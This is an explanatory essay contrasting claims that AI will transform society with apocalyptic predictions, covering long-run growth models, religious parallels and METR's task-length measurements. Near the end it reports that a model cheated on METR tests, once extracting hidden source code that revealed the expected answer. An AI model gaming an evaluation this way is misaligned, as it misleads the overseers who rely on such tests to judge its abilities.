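For misuse or war to become an existential catastrophe, someone has to cause the destruction deliberately or by mistake, defences have to fail, and the survivors have to be unable to recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be among the worst disasters in history, but the survivors could rebuild.

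A human dictatorship might be harder to recover from, especially if a small group replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to itself, as *AI 2027* describes. The scenario's slowdown ending leaves open whether the committee that controls the AI will ever give up its power. The risk of dictatorship makes misuse harder to guard against, because restricting the most capable systems to a few trusted people keeps them away from terrorists but gives those few people the means to take over.

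## How a claim of transformation differs from an apocalyptic prediction

People who say that AI will end the world as we know it may mean that jobs, schools and elections will stop working as they do now, which is the transformation thesis, or that nearly everyone will die, which is an apocalyptic prediction. An apocalyptic prediction is a forecast of an approaching, decisive end of the present world. Some of these predictions end with the destruction, while others include a better world after it.

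The two kinds of claim differ on five points:

| | Transformation thesis | Apocalyptic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What ends | A way of living, working or governing | Human life, or its prospects |
| Is the outcome good? | Open | Settled in advance, as ruin or as paradise after ruin |
| How it happens | A process | A decisive event |
| Who can correct mistakes | The people who live through it | Nobody, once it has happened |
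| What to do about it | Adapt, and make society more resilient | Prevent it, or make sure of being saved |

The Industrial Revolution was a transformation on all five points. Over several generations, it ended a way of life based on muscle power and small workshops, and historians still debate whether its early decades were good for workers. British mill owners employed very young children until 1833, when Parliament banned most textile mills from hiring anyone under nine. The ban came too late for many children, but Parliament had survived industrialisation and could still pass laws to limit its harms. People adapted to industry with schools, sewers and labour laws.

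Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast differs from a claim of transformation on all five points, which is why they want to prevent superintelligence rather than help people adapt to it.

The advice depends mainly on whether people could correct a mistake afterwards, and the speed of change is a poor guide to that. People might still be able to tax and regulate an economy that growth of 30 percent a year had remade within a decade, yet be unable to reverse a decline that took fifty years.

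### Neither claim implies the other

Farming and industry were transformations without a catastrophe, and a nuclear war over a rival's AI could be a catastrophe without a transformation.

Extinction might look like the greatest transformation of all, in which case anyone who predicted it would also be predicting a transformation. But the transformation thesis is about how human societies work, and extinction would leave no societies. So let T stand for AI transforming society while people are still living in it, and let C stand for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Then

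P(C) = P(T) × P(C|T) + P(not T) × P(C|not T)

Here P(C|T) is the probability of a catastrophe if the transformation happens, and P(C|not T) is the probability of one if it doesn't.

Suppose Maya thinks a transformation is 60 percent likely and would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Leo is 90 percent sure of a transformation but thinks it would carry only a 2 percent risk. Both think the risk would be 1 percent without one.

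| | P(T) | P(C\|T) | P(C\|not T) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 6.4% |
| Leo | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.9% |
| Maya, once surer of a transformation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 8.2% |

Leo is much surer than Maya that AI will transform society, yet his estimate of the risk is less than a third of hers. If Maya reads strong growth figures and raises P(T) to 0.8, but changes nothing else, her estimate of the risk rises only from 6.4 to 8.2 percent. If she were certain of a transformation, her estimate would still be only 10 percent. To raise it further, she would need evidence about what happens during a transformation, such as whether AI systems acquire harmful goals and whether people notice in time.

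The same news can affect both questions. If AI progress turned out to be faster than Maya expected, she might also conclude that people would have less time to fix mistakes, and raise P(C|T) to 0.15. Her total would then be 12.2 percent. Raising P(C|T) may be reasonable, but it is a second judgement, and she needs a separate reason for it.

A very high forecast of catastrophe requires confidence in a transformation. Someone who accepts the 1 percent figure and puts the risk of catastrophe at 90 percent must be about 90 percent sure of a transformation, even if he thinks a transformation would certainly cause one. Good evidence against a transformation would therefore undermine his forecast, but good evidence for one would do little to persuade Leo to expect a catastrophe.

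### What scholars of religion mean by apocalypse

"Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for revelation or unveiling, as Bible Odyssey's *What Is an Apocalypse?* explains. In the late 1970s, a group of scholars defined an apocalypse as a type of ancient writing. In their definition, which the Jesuit scholar Felix Just reproduces, an otherworldly being reveals to a human both a supernatural world and a future salvation. Other scholars later added that these writings are meant to explain the audience's present circumstances and influence their behaviour with divine authority.

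The best-known example is the book of Revelation, the last in the Christian Bible. An angel shows its author, John, a vision of what must soon take place. The world is divided between God and the forces of evil, and good people suffer for now under evil. After terrible destruction, God defeats the forces of evil, judges the dead and replaces the old heaven and earth with new ones. An apocalypse in this sense has a revelation, a divided world, an end that is near and a renewed creation.

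By that standard, a forecast that AI will simply kill everyone is only partly apocalyptic, because nothing better follows. Moynihan, a historian of the idea of human extinction, considers this difference crucial in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He regards the idea of extinction as distinctly modern. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe because justice is finally done, whereas extinction ends that order because the beings who care about justice disappear and the physical universe carries on without them.

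In everyday usage, the meaning of "apocalyptic" has shifted from revelation towards disaster, and scholars have partly followed. The working definition in *Apocalypticism* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements (CenSAMM), covers belief in the possible destruction of the world, but also belief in the "radical transformation" of the existing social, political or religious order. Read literally, this might include Davidson's forecast of explosive growth. CenSAMM calls the definition loose and imperfect, and a broad one suits a dictionary that has to cover many movements. But under this definition, a critic can correctly call a forecast apocalyptic without showing that the forecaster expects anyone to die.

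### Salvation by machine

Promises that AI will save people often follow the pattern of religious apocalypticism more closely than warnings that it will kill them do. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: a feeling of alienation in the world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the belief that people will receive purified bodies to live in it. He found all three in popular science books about robots and AI.

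Geraci's main examples in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In their view, as Geraci describes it, the body alienates people because they learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. They predict that machines will soon far surpass human intelligence and that people will be able to "upload" their minds by copying them into computers. People could then live forever as software and even bring back the dead as detailed simulations. Eventually, intelligent machines would spread through the universe and turn ordinary matter into something that thinks. Moravec and Kurzweil present this future as inevitable, just as ancient believers presented God's plan.

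The parallel isn't exact. Kurzweil bases his forecast on the exponential growth of computing power, which anyone can check against the figures, rather than on a revelation like the one John says an angel gave him, which nobody can check. The divide Geraci describes is also between mind and body rather than good and evil. Still, the language is often openly religious. Kurzweil has called the work a "spiritual quest", and The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) found a creed-like tone in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, which twice contains the words "We believe in evolution".

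Geraci thinks these promises matter whether or not they are plausible, because they influence what the public expects and what governments fund. He reports that Kurzweil spoke to the United States Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill, and partly credits such advocacy for Congress doubling its spending on the field. The influence of this advocacy is hard to verify, since nanotechnology also had supporters with no interest in immortality.

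Geraci's comparison with Japan is more informative. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. In both cases, robots can take part in sacred life without anyone escaping the body or the world ending. Since people with much the same machines have told quite different stories about them, the apocalyptic story comes partly from Western culture and partly from the technology.

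### Whether a religious pattern counts against a claim

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay published by the US-based Social Science Research Council, describes six stages in stories about the end of the world. The world is corrupt, a prophet warns of disaster, and people suffer. Humanity then comes close to perishing, a higher power intervenes, and paradise follows. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are flawed, technologists foretell superintelligence, and workers lose their jobs. A system with the wrong goals then threatens everyone until researchers solve the alignment problem, and people live in abundance. Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

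A warning can fit the apocalyptic pattern and still be true, as one of Thelot's own examples shows. In a secular version of the story, scientists take the place of the higher power by diverting an asteroid at the last second. But real asteroids hit the Earth. If astronomers found a large one on its way, their warning would fit the first stages of the pattern, and governments would be foolish to ignore it because of that resemblance.

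Religion News Service also points out that both religious and AI warnings tend to include a condition. Some people will be spared if they are faithful, or if developers align AI with human values. A doctor's warning that a patient will die if she refuses surgery is also conditional, and it may well be true.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski also called the fear of AI "Religion 2.0", in a talk that Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarises. His more useful objection was that intelligence is not a single quantity that someone can increase, and that even Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier. If he is right, a superintelligence might be much less powerful than pessimists expect. That would be a reason to lower P(C|T) whether or not the fear of AI resembles a religion.

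Philosophers had a similar argument about the idea of progress. Moynihan recounts how Karl Löwith claimed in 1949 that modern belief in progress was Christian expectation in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea, which people had used to fill the gap left when the promised end of the world failed to arrive. He thought people sometimes expected too much of progress, such as a final purpose for history, because Christianity had taught them to want one, but that the idea itself could still be sound.

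Moynihan similarly thinks the danger from AI may be entirely real, but that old religious habits distort how people picture it. One such habit is the hope that a well-aligned AGI will find a final, perfect answer to every human disagreement. Anyone who believed that might want to impose the answer everywhere and forever. He thinks people need to be able to keep revising their values, so a permanent answer would be a mistake even if the AI worked as its makers intended.

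AI research may not have inherited all of its similarities to theology. Moynihan notes that medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished between how God has acted and the much wider range of things an all-powerful God could do. AI researchers make a similar distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. But anyone who thinks carefully about an agent much more powerful than people will wonder what constrains it, even if they have read no theology.

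When a claim follows a religious pattern, its popularity is weaker evidence that it is true, because a story can spread just by being familiar and exciting. This is a reason to check the arguments more carefully, but some people go further and refuse to trust any argument that resembles an old mistake. A commenter on *The AI Messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that this kind of modesty has no natural stopping point and, if applied consistently, would lead people to accept a one-in-three chance that they are asleep.

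A prediction can resemble religious prophecy and still describe a real danger. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues that Toby Ord's claims about AI are more like the prophecies of some evangelicals than the warnings of climate scientists, but it still describes AI as a very real risk to humanity. Opponents of climate scientists call them fanatics too, and the scientists can answer with temperature records. People who predict an AI catastrophe need similar evidence, and comparing their prediction with the book of Revelation can't show whether that evidence exists.

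### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

Someone can be confident of a transformation and still refuse to say how it will end. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) takes this position in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He argues that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with no truly radical technological change and with their country dominant in much of the world. He says AI will bring radical change, and that American dominance may not last either. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2023) praised the essay but thought that radical technological change had already been under way for more than a decade.

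Cowen mainly compares AI to the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's time really knew what the press would lead to. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen argues that if people cannot foresee such effects, they should adopt "radical agnosticism" about AI and treat every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together, so people who keep arguing about the future tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

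He still recommends going ahead with AI. He says the old stability is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and with it they at least get some benefit. He supports alignment work and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to conclude "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If an alien starship a hundred miles long were approaching the Earth, he argues, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it would do.

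Alexander considers three ways to repair Cowen's argument. One is to read Cowen as saying that major inventions have never killed humanity, so the chance must be close to zero. Alexander answers that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, and claim that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time. In some of those cases one species may simply have evolved into the next, and Alexander doesn't offer the count as a serious estimate. He uses it to show that somebody has to argue for one comparison over the other.

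Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one possibility among many. But if someone lists a hundred things the aliens might do, each doesn't automatically have a 1 percent chance, because some may be far more likely than others. Or he might think that a danger nobody has proved can be ignored. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

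Alexander put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 percent, and complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean almost any number. The complaint seems fair, because a person who recommends going ahead is acting as if P(C|T) were fairly small, and probably wouldn't recommend it if he thought it was one half. Cowen also says that AI's good effects will considerably outweigh the bad, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can foresee them.

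But Alexander's own rule, that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent probability, depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Extinction gets half if the options are "extinction" and "survival", but a third if they are "extinction", "survival in wealth" and "survival in poverty". Alexander had just criticised this dependence. Uncertainty alone therefore supports neither Cowen's low number nor any particular high one.

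Distant effects may also be harder to predict than immediate ones. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a LessWrong post by someone who rejects the claim that doom is nearly inevitable, gives the example of a nuclear power station. Engineers can predict that a particular design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. Similarly, people could foresee a flaw in how companies train an AI system without being able to predict the AI economy of 2100.

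The printing press is also a poor guide to irreversible dangers. Cowen says that anyone redoing world history would choose to have the press, despite the wars. But people can make that judgement, and learn from the damage, only because printing didn't kill everyone.

Cowen's claim that the old stability is ending anyway is stronger, and Alexander barely addresses it. If war or a pandemic could ruin the world without AI, then delaying AI has risks too. But this argument supports building AI eventually, not as fast as possible. People who accept it could still want the slower course that Kokotajlo's team proposes.

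The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes an interview in which Cowen says he has never been convinced that AI will destroy the world. That fits his agnosticism, since a person could say this without being convinced that AI is safe.

### Resilience and prevention

Prevention means stopping something from going wrong, while resilience means limiting the damage when it does and recovering from it. Suppose a society faces a 2 percent chance each year of a serious AI failure, so that it should expect about one over fifty years. If people can survive such a failure, they can repair the damage and remove the cause. But if the first failure would kill everyone, the society has only about a 36 percent chance of lasting the fifty years, and no recovery plan can improve that chance.

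This is why Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to keep control, favour stronger defences, while MIRI wants a halt. The two sides disagree partly about the facts. If Narayanan and Kapoor came to believe that the first serious failure would be the last, they would have much less reason to rely on recovery.

Maya's figures can help compare policies. Better safety research might halve the risk of catastrophe if a transformation happens, from 10 to 5 percent, which would cut her total risk from 6.4 to 3.4 percent. A ban that halved the chance of a transformation, from 60 to 30 percent, would cut the total to 3.7 percent. The gain in safety is similar, but the ban would also reduce the chance of getting the new medicines and higher incomes that a good transformation could bring. Retraining workers and reforming taxes might leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged, but they would make a transformation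 better for the people who lived through it.

Many measures guard against both ordinary disasters and existential catastrophes. Stocks of protective equipment and the ability to make vaccines quickly would help in an ordinary epidemic, and could also stop an engineered one from becoming an existential catastrophe. Hospitals and power grids that can run without AI would help in a brief breakdown, and would make it easier to switch off a dangerous system for good.

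Prevention can also be dangerous if governments use the threat of extinction to justify unlimited surveillance or permanent rule by a few people. Moynihan suggests aiming for a world that is "survivable rather than solved", resilient enough to last and free enough for people to disagree. This seems a sensible limit on both kinds of policy, though it gives little help in deciding how much freedom to give up for how much safety.

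### Gradual disempowerment as a borderline case

Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, has features of both a transformation and an apocalyptic prediction. It resembles a transformation because it would end a way of running society, while people might stay alive and even become richer, and because it would be a process with no decisive day. But Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, so they do not leave open whether the outcome is good.

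It is hard to say whether people could reverse disempowerment. Unlike after an extinction, billions of people might still be alive to try, but they might have no jobs to strike from, no officials who would obey them and no clear idea of how the machines reach decisions. Their loss of influence could therefore be practically irreversible.

A forecast of existential catastrophe need not be an apocalyptic prediction. It can describe a future with neither a final battle nor a renewed creation, which would have almost nothing in common with a religious apocalypse. A critic who compares every AI warning to Revelation will misjudge such a forecast.

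The probability of catastrophe also depends on which outcomes count as catastrophes. Suppose Maya's 10 percent covered only extinction, and she now adds a further 10 percent chance that a transformation would lead to permanent disempowerment. Her P(C|T) rises to 20 percent, and her total risk nearly doubles, from 6.4 to 12.4 percent, although she has learned nothing new about AI. Forecasters who publish different probabilities of catastrophe may be counting different outcomes.

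The right response is also mixed, because people would have to adapt to AI in offices and ministries while making sure they could still take the work back. A country might lose that ability without noticing. In 2040 its officials might still know how to run the tax office without AI, but by 2060 the last of them might have retired. To guard against this, the government could keep training people for the work and have them run the office without AI for a few weeks each year. That would be expensive, and it would look wasteful as long as the AI performed well.

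## What the long record of economic growth can show

Economic growth has sped up before, first after people took up farming and again after they built factories. Many supporters of the transformation thesis take this as evidence that growth could speed up again. Their argument can be made without judging how good today's AI systems are, but it relies on estimates of output for thousands of years in which nobody kept economic statistics.

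### Hanson's three modes of growth

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides two million years of world output into three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode, output doubles at a steady pace. A draft of the paper, which Hanson (1998) revised in May 2000, gives these figures for his preferred model:

| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
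|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times faster |

When Hanson wrote, output was actually doubling about every 15 years. He explained the gap by saying the world was still in the middle of a slow transition from farming to industry.

He forecast a fourth mode by assuming the next jump would be about as large as an earlier one. Dividing 6.3 years by 246 gives a doubling time of 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by 144 gives 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow several millionfold in a year.

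The same data are also consistent with a forecast of much slower growth. Hanson's second model splits the move to industry into two smaller jumps and fits the data almost equally well. In that model, the latest jump cut the economy's doubling time from 58 years to 15, so another jump of the same size would cut it to about 4 years. That is growth of 19 percent a year, which is not explosive by Davidson's definition. The forecast doubling time can therefore be two weeks or four years, depending on whether industrialisation counts as one jump or two.

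Hanson's own forecasts also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from June 1998, he expected the next growth mode to have a doubling time of between one month and four years (Hanson 1998). By December 2000 he expected a doubling time measured in days, though he wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" this. The possible dates varied even more. In his preferred model, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had. Other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120.

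He also tested his second model using only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and output grew 37-fold. The model deserves some credit, because growth did speed up after 1900. But industrialisation was well under way by then, so the test shows that the model could follow a jump in growth that had already started, not that anyone could use it to predict a new one.

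### Roodman's single curve

Other researchers see one accelerating curve instead of separate modes. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They probably chose the exact day as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to output instead of population. He describes the work for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and sets out the mathematics in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). His main data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. For the first year, he assumes that four million people each produced $400 worth of goods. His equation resembles the simple model of the feedback loop, with output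 in place of technology and an exponent of about 0.55, so the growth rate rises by about 46 percent each time output doubles.

Roodman added random shocks to this equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one of them output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories, which is a good fit for such a simple model.

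When Roodman started the simulations from the actual output of 2019, output reached infinity by 2047 in half of them. Other choices of data gave median dates from 2041 to 2060. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth by 2043.

Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make runaway growth possible but not inevitable. Instead, the chance of avoiding it forever came out at about 1 in 10^69. He doesn't believe that output will become infinite, but he concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off. In one simulation, where economic activity used up natural resources, output began to explode and then fell to zero.

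### Where the curve went wrong

Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each period from earlier data alone. It underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations based on data up to 1700, and the results for 1870 and 1913 were similarly extreme. From 1960 onwards, growth did not accelerate as much as the model predicted.

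One reason is that the model takes account of how large the economy is but not of how fast it has been growing lately. A smooth curve with Roodman's exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been rising by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. In fact, output had taken 19 years to double, which is less than 4 percent a year. (This is also a problem for Hanson's preferred model, in which growth should have been moving towards a doubling every 6.3 years.)

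The predicted date has also moved later. With data up to 2000, Roodman's median date for runaway growth was 2031, or 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, or 28 years away, so the predicted wait had shortened by only three years in 19 years. Roodman's paper appeared online again in May 2026, still with no data after 2019.

Davidson isn't surprised that growth stopped accelerating after about 1880, because he thinks extra output stopped leading to extra inventors once richer families had fewer children. A commenter on *Modeling the human trajectory* thinks it natural for a model of early growth to stop working at some point.

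Roodman replies that steady growth is puzzling too. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same rate. But if Davidson is right about the cause, growth will return to its old curve only if something restores the link between output and the supply of researchers. AI might do that, but evidence that it will has to come from studying AI.

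### How much of the record is guesswork

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reports that most data on growth before modern times are extremely unreliable. He traced the population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE in a classic paper by the economist Michael Kremer to a single speculative paragraph in a much older historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones joked in their own defence that they had "not often" pulled numbers out of the sky. Roodman takes his population figures from the same atlas.

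Estimates of income are no firmer. Where Roodman had no figure for income per head before 1500, he assumed it rose and fell with population. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in his series world income per head falls slightly between 1300 and 1400. He acknowledges this weakness.

He also tested how much errors of this kind might matter. Lowering all the early figures by their estimated margin of error moved the median date only from 2047 to 2050, and raising them all moved it only to 2043. But because the test moved all the figures in the same direction, it didn't cover errors in opposite directions, such as a figure for the year 1 that is too low and a figure for 1000 that is too high. Errors like that could create or hide an acceleration.

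Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, shows that the evidence for an early acceleration in growth can depend on a single estimate, the size of the economy in the year 1. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have expanded it 13,000-fold. That is far too much to be credible, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and the economy only doubled in the next 1,500 years, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold expansion, which is much more plausible and no longer implies an early acceleration.

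### One curve or separate jumps

Garfinkel concludes that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well as one accelerating curve. He analysed population figures up to 1700 and found that plausible values of the exponent ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes the value for steady growth and comes close to Roodman's estimate.

Christiano objects that a model with separate jumps has an unfair advantage. It should fit better because it has so many numbers to adjust, with a growth rate for each period and a date for each jump. He adds that growth rose gradually after 1500, the period with the best data, as the single curve implies. Garfinkel answers that a sudden change in a few countries would look gradual in world totals because it takes centuries to spread. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also fed a larger population in the Old World, a gain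 that could happen only once.

The dispute matters because the two patterns support different forecasts. If growth follows a single curve, a larger economy grows faster, and a forecaster should expect another acceleration unless something prevents it. If growth came in separate jumps, each had its own cause. Farmers could build up herds and draft animals, but foragers on the move could not. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, high wages in England made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Neither cause makes a third jump likely. Anyone who expects AI to produce one has to show that it can change the economy as deeply as farming or coal did.

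Roodman accepts that growth may have come in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over. But in a comment on Garfinkel's post, he points out that separate jumps don't rule out runaway growth. If Hanson's next growth mode doubled output within days, another could follow within days. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

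Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the data, since nobody can establish the shape of a curve from guesses. Christiano's conclusion is modest enough to hold anyway. He thinks the record supports only "maybe, maybe not", but that this is still a large change in view for people who assume the future will resemble the last few decades.

Newer work on productivity gives some support to separate jumps. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It finds that productivity grows by a steady amount each year, rather than by the steady percentage that economists usually assume. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points every year, it grows by 2 percent in the first year but by only 1 percent once it has reached 200. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth*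 (Philippon, 2023), found that the yearly gain had stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These results are about productivity, so they don't directly refute a curve fitted to total output. But on this account, the percentage growth rate of productivity falls over time and rises only when the yearly gain steps up.

### What two precedents can support

Even if the early figures were perfect, they would show only two large jumps. To get a starting estimate, or base rate, a forecaster has to choose a set of past cases, called a reference class, and the estimate depends largely on that choice. The table below uses Hanson's two jumps and his count of about 26 doublings of world output since 2 million BCE.

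| What the forecaster counts | Two jumps in | Chance of another within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries since 2 million BCE | 20,000 centuries | 0.01% |
| Centuries since 10,000 BCE | 120 centuries | 1.7% |
| Doublings of world output | 26 doublings | 29%, if growth stays at 3% a year |

Counting doublings seems the most sensible of the three, since far more invention and trade happen in a century now than in a century of the Stone Age. However, it assumes that a growing economy brings jumps closer. Its estimate of 29 percent is also very imprecise because it rests on only two events, and the usual 95 percent confidence range runs from about 4 to 71 percent.

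One could also count only the 150 years of steady growth in income per head that Davidson describes. This period has much better data and institutions more like today's, but it is too short to contain the kind of jump in question. The longer record is also hard to dismiss. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows that growth rates have varied by a factor of about 100,000 over the whole record, so a constant rate describes it poorly.

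Survivorship bias is a further problem. When Roodman extended his data back to one million BCE, his model implied a 98 percent chance that early humans' economic growth would never take off. If that figure were right, human history would be a very lucky case, and people could study it only because growth did take off. The earlier jumps would then be weak evidence about the chance of another.

The economic historian J. Bradford DeLong, who compiled the output estimates that Hanson used, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the past. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, DeLong (2013) agrees with Shalizi that the Singularity has already happened, and adds that people may never again see such a profound change so quickly.

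### What output leaves out

Output is only one measure of a transformation. The charts that Muehlhauser made in 2017, on which the Industrial Revolution stands out so clearly, cover six others:

- life expectancy at birth
- income per head
- the share of people in extreme poverty
- the energy each person uses per day
- the capacity to make war
- the share of people living in a democracy

In a follow-up post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, he notes that income per head fell between 1000 and 1300 and later recovered. Both changes probably mattered a great deal to people at the time, but they look like a flat line on a chart that includes the industrial era. He calls the whole account speculative.

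The six measures strengthen the case that the Industrial Revolution was a change in kind, because they show that it affected far more than the number of goods. But factories, coal and modern medicine changed several of the measures at once, so the six mostly reflect a single event and count as one precedent rather than six.

Some of the measures are also disputed. *Capitalism and extreme poverty* criticises a well-known long-run chart of poverty for joining two kinds of data. The figures since 1981 come from household surveys, which count some of the food that families grow for themselves, while the older ones come from estimates of national output. If landowners fenced off common land where villagers had gathered food and fuel, measured output could rise while the villagers became poorer.

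The adoption of farming is the clearest case of output rising while welfare fell. When people gave up hunting and gathering, they became "shorter, sicker, and more unequal", according to *WEEK 2*, DeLong's (2026) notes for a graduate course. World output rose anyway, because many more people were living near subsistence. Output can also understate gains in welfare. A study of England between 1760 and 1850, published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2022), found that better health added more to welfare than higher material living standards did.

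Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on how happy people were or how good their relationships were. His measure of political freedom is narrow, since a village that ran its own affairs under a distant king would count as unfree.

Power and belief can change greatly while income per head hardly changes. The economist Angus Maddison, whose work underlies most long-run estimates of income, put world income per head at $467 in the year 1 and $453 in the year 1000, with no estimate in between. In that time the western Roman Empire fell, and Christianity and Islam spread across much of the world. If people handed their decisions over to machines, growth figures might also show little change.

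## Whether AI progress is already changing economies and research

If AI is going to speed up economic growth, the signs should appear first inside the companies that build it and last in national statistics. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits that order. AI systems can finish much longer tasks than they could two years ago, and research at one leading company has probably sped up, but American productivity is growing no faster than its average since 1947.

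### The length of task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR expects the system to succeed half the time. METR times experts on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system and works out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A system that completed nine in ten of the ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and one in ten of the day-long tasks would have a two-hour horizon, though it might finish a two-hour task in minutes.

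METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A few months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the doubling time may have been four months in 2024. Over two years, horizons grow about 11-fold if they double every seven months and 64-fold if they double every four.

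The newest values are less reliable than the older ones, mainly because METR ran short of hard tasks. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. When a system passes almost every task, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long.

Cheating makes the values even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon therefore depends heavily on how METR counts runs that involve cheating.

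*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's latest results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse when a task required judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

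Judgement is harder to train than programming or mathematics, because a model can't quickly check whether it chose well. METR's original tasks all came from software and research, so they also provide little evidence about other professions. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released a test of long, realistic tasks in 11 fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, puts the best score at 12 percent, with every model scoring zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores, and models often improve quickly on a new test, so these results don't establish a lasting limit on what models can do.

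*AI 2027* predicted the rapid growth in what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't, but the growth doesn't contradict their thesis, which is about what happens after a capable model exists. The gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on messy ones is closer to what they expected. Kapoor told reporters that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended work.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

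A time horizon can't show whether AI is speeding up research, and Anthropic argues that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. So those companies largely measure themselves, and they have commercial reasons to look advanced and political reasons to look safe.

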